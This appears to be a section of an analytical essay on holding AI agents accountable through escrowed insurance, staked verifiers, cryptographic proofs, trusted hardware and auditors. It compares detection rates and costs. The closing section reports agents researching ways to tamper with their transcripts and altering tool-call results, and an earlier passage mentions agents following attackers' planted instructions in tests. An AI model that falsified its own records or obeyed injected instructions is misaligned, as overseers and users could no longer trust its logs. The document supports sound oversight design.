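Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system in which an agent's provider puts its own money in escrow for users to back a promise that a program can check, such as "email only these recipients". The software that connects the model to its tools logs every tool call. After each entry, it sends the user a signed hash of the log so far, so the provider can't later change the log without detection.

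A user who suspects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to send its log to a trusted verifier, who runs the promise's program on it. If the log is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the user wins automatically.

The system costs less than a cent per session in blockchain fees. It caught 63.6 percent of 709 runs in which an agent broke a rule or carried out an attacker's instructions. After the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8 percent. The system raised false alarms in 7.4 percent of the honest runs. If users claimed $100 for each false alarm, the provider would lose an average of $7.40 per honest session.

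The detection rates are probably too optimistic. About 60 percent of the violations came from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. Hua and colleagues wrote promises that targeted the test's attacks, including a ban on sending one particular phishing link, and caught 93 percent. A real provider wouldn't know the link in advance. On a test of customer-service agents, the system caught 18 percent of violations at first and 60 percent with the better records.

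The provider's reserve can also run out. It funds claims in the order users file them, so once it is empty, later victims wait until the provider adds more money. A dishonest provider could trigger breaches in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself. Even so, users may have little else to rely on. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

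### Insurance and claims that arrive together

Deb and colleagues designed their insurance scheme, STAKESURE, to pay all claims at once. Validators set aside a fixed share of their stake as cover. Exchanges and bridges bid for this cover and buy it early enough that an attack on the ledger can't reverse the purchase. If validators sign two conflicting versions of the ledger, the system gives the buyers the share set aside and burns the rest of those validators' stake. A successful attack always costs the attackers at least a third of all stake, so the scheme sells no more cover than that third can fund.

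If the service in the running example copied this and set aside 80 percent of slashed stake for cover, the $1.2 million lost by six corrupt verifiers would support up to $960,000 of cover, slightly less than the $1 million the company needs. The remaining $240,000 would be burned. An attacker could buy all the cover, recover $960,000 of its own slashed stake, and lose only $240,000 plus the premiums while stealing $1 million from an uninsured company. A client without cover should therefore count only the burned part as a deterrent.

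The auction requires at least a dollar of stake that the system can slash for every dollar of cover, so it doesn't let the same stake protect more value. The scheme also relies on proof of conflicting signatures, and a false verdict about an AI agent seldom produces that proof.

Ordinary insurers can hold less capital than the total cover they sell because their clients rarely all claim in the same year. Suppose 1,000 companies each have $1 million of cover and a 1 percent chance of a total loss in a year. Backing all of that cover in full would take $1 billion, but if the losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million is enough in all but about one year in 650.

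This assumption fits AI agents poorly. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. If a defect in one model affected 200 of the 1,000 companies, claims would total $200 million, and the $20 million reserve would pay a tenth of that. The clients would bear the rest unless a reinsurer or a government covered it.

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that insurers post stake on behalf of agents. The agent pays a premium and lets the insurer inspect its private logs through trusted hardware. A user who suffers a loss files a claim with the insurer. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post a bond and take the dispute to a verifier, and a successful claim is paid from the insurer's stake. Specialist insurers could cover different risks, with a master insurer above them.

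This gives someone with money at risk a reason to watch the agent, which is an improvement on a registry where nobody has such a reason. However, the insurer's stake isn't part of what deters the agent in Hu and Chen's model, where the agent stays honest if its own deposit plus the value of its future business exceeds what it can gain by cheating. If the operator in the running example has a $100,000 deposit and expects another $300,000 from future business, it would still gain by stealing the $1 million. The insurer's stake would then compensate the company.

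The model also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the insurer's stake covers the loss. It covers only one agent at a time. An insurer with $1 million of stake behind ten agents, each with $1 million at risk, meets the condition for each agent separately but could pay only a tenth of the losses if all ten failed together. Hu and Chen list correlated failures from shared models as an open problem.

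Fortune (2026) describes another proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, by researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia and two startups. It combines escrow, collateral and insurance. In their simulation of 5,000 transactions, insurance reduced users' losses by 24 to 61 percent, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*. Even in the best case, users bore 39 percent of the losses. The collateral deterred 15 to 20 percent of risky transactions, but that result depends on how the researchers assumed agents would respond to collateral.

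Pricing is difficult too. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that if every customer pays the same premium, those with low-risk agents subsidise those with financial agents and then leave. The paper offers a way to set separate prices, but only for jobs with defined tasks and permissions. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard corporate policies. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and standards.

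### Proofs, trusted hardware and auditors

Besides staked re-runs, *ERC-8004* allows cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware for high-stakes tasks, as Xiong and colleagues note. A company could also hire an auditor it can sue. Comparable prices for these methods are hard to find, but their costs grow in different ways.

| Method | Main cost | What it can establish | If the value at risk rises tenfold |
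|---|---|---|---|
| Staked re-runs | Re-runs, plus $1.67 of stake per dollar at risk | The output matches the declared model | Ten times the stake |
| Cryptographic proof | Computing time to produce the proof | The declared model produced the output | No change |
| Trusted hardware | Suitable processors and security work | Which code ran | No change, but a bigger reward for breaking it |
| Legally liable auditor | Professional fees and liability insurance | An expert opinion, including on whether the action was sensible | Probably higher fees and more insurance |

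Cryptographic proofs have an advantage for large sums because a bribe can't make a false proof valid. If the machines used for the 13.9-hour proof in *Seal, Then Sample* cost $100 an hour, the proof costs $1,390. That is less than the cost of a day's stake at 1 percent for any action above about $30 million. For a $10,000 action, a day's stake costs 46 cents, so the proof would be far too expensive.

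Trusted hardware is faster, but Hu and Chen warn that attackers can exploit flaws in it or infer its secrets from signals such as timing. They suggest combining it with other safeguards. The cost of finding such a flaw doesn't depend on how much money the hardware protects, and an attacker who finds one may be able to use it against many clients.

An auditor can answer questions that the other methods can't, such as whether a fund was really "low-risk". A court can then decide whether the auditor was careless, whereas a staked vote has no outside judge. Auditors are cheaper because they don't have to lock up $1.67 for every dollar at risk and can back many clients with the same assets. Like insurers, though, they could face many claims at once. Lawsuits are also slow, auditors can limit their liability by contract, and a company can't easily sue an anonymous verifier in another country.

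### Growing the stake, for and against

The best argument for staking is that the supply of stake can respond to demand. Deb and colleagues expect a shortage of cover to raise its price, which would attract more stake. Ethereum's own stake is worth about 17 times what EigenCloud holds, so there is plenty of ether to attract. Even if restakers earned a hundred times their current return, the cost for actions that settle within a day would be below 0.03 percent of the amount moved. Staking also works between strangers who could never take each other to court. Fortune points out that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent makes a disastrous trade.

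Critics can still object that stake is weakest where companies most need it. Covering a single irreversible transfer of $1 billion would take 40 percent of EigenCloud's deposits, and a fall in ether's price could make the theft profitable before anyone could add more stake. If a false verdict takes a year to expose, the stake costs 1.67 percent of the transfer even at the lowest rate. If nobody ever exposes it, no amount of stake helps. A cap or an independent reviewer protects the company whether or not the verifiers have staked anything.

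The first argument is convincing for frequent, repeatable actions of moderate size, although almost nobody pays for such a service yet. But the critics seem right about very large or irreversible actions.

### Agents that are more capable than their verifiers

A verifier can catch some kinds of misconduct without being as capable as the agent. It can re-run a model that it couldn't have built, and a simple program can check an address against a list of approved ones. Checking can also be much easier than doing the work. For example, a single input can show that a program fails.

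But a capable agent may interfere with the evidence. Hua and colleagues cite METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found agents researching ways to tamper with their transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. Hua's team therefore assumes that the agent can't modify the software that records its actions. That assumption becomes harder to defend as agents get better at breaking into computers. The team's system also has access only to what a tool call records. If an agent runs a command on a computer, the log can show that the user approved that exact command but not what the command did.

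There is little direct evidence on whether staked verifiers can judge agents more capable than themselves, and judging them is likely to get harder quickly. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a person who reviews the full record of such a task would have about eight times as much to read after a year.

A larger stake doesn't make a verifier better at judging complicated investments. Suppose honest verifiers judge such an investment correctly 70 percent of the time and lose their $200,000 stake whenever a reliable appeal shows they were wrong. Each appealed verdict then costs them $60,000 on average. Doubling the stake would double that cost, so sensible verifiers would refuse the work.

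Verifiers could use a model as capable as the agent, but strong models make many of the same errors, and an agent could first test its arguments on the same model. Baxi avoids the problem by letting agents earn money only from tasks a program can check. This rules out strategic work without clearly defined objectives, where a company might most want an agent more capable than its staff.
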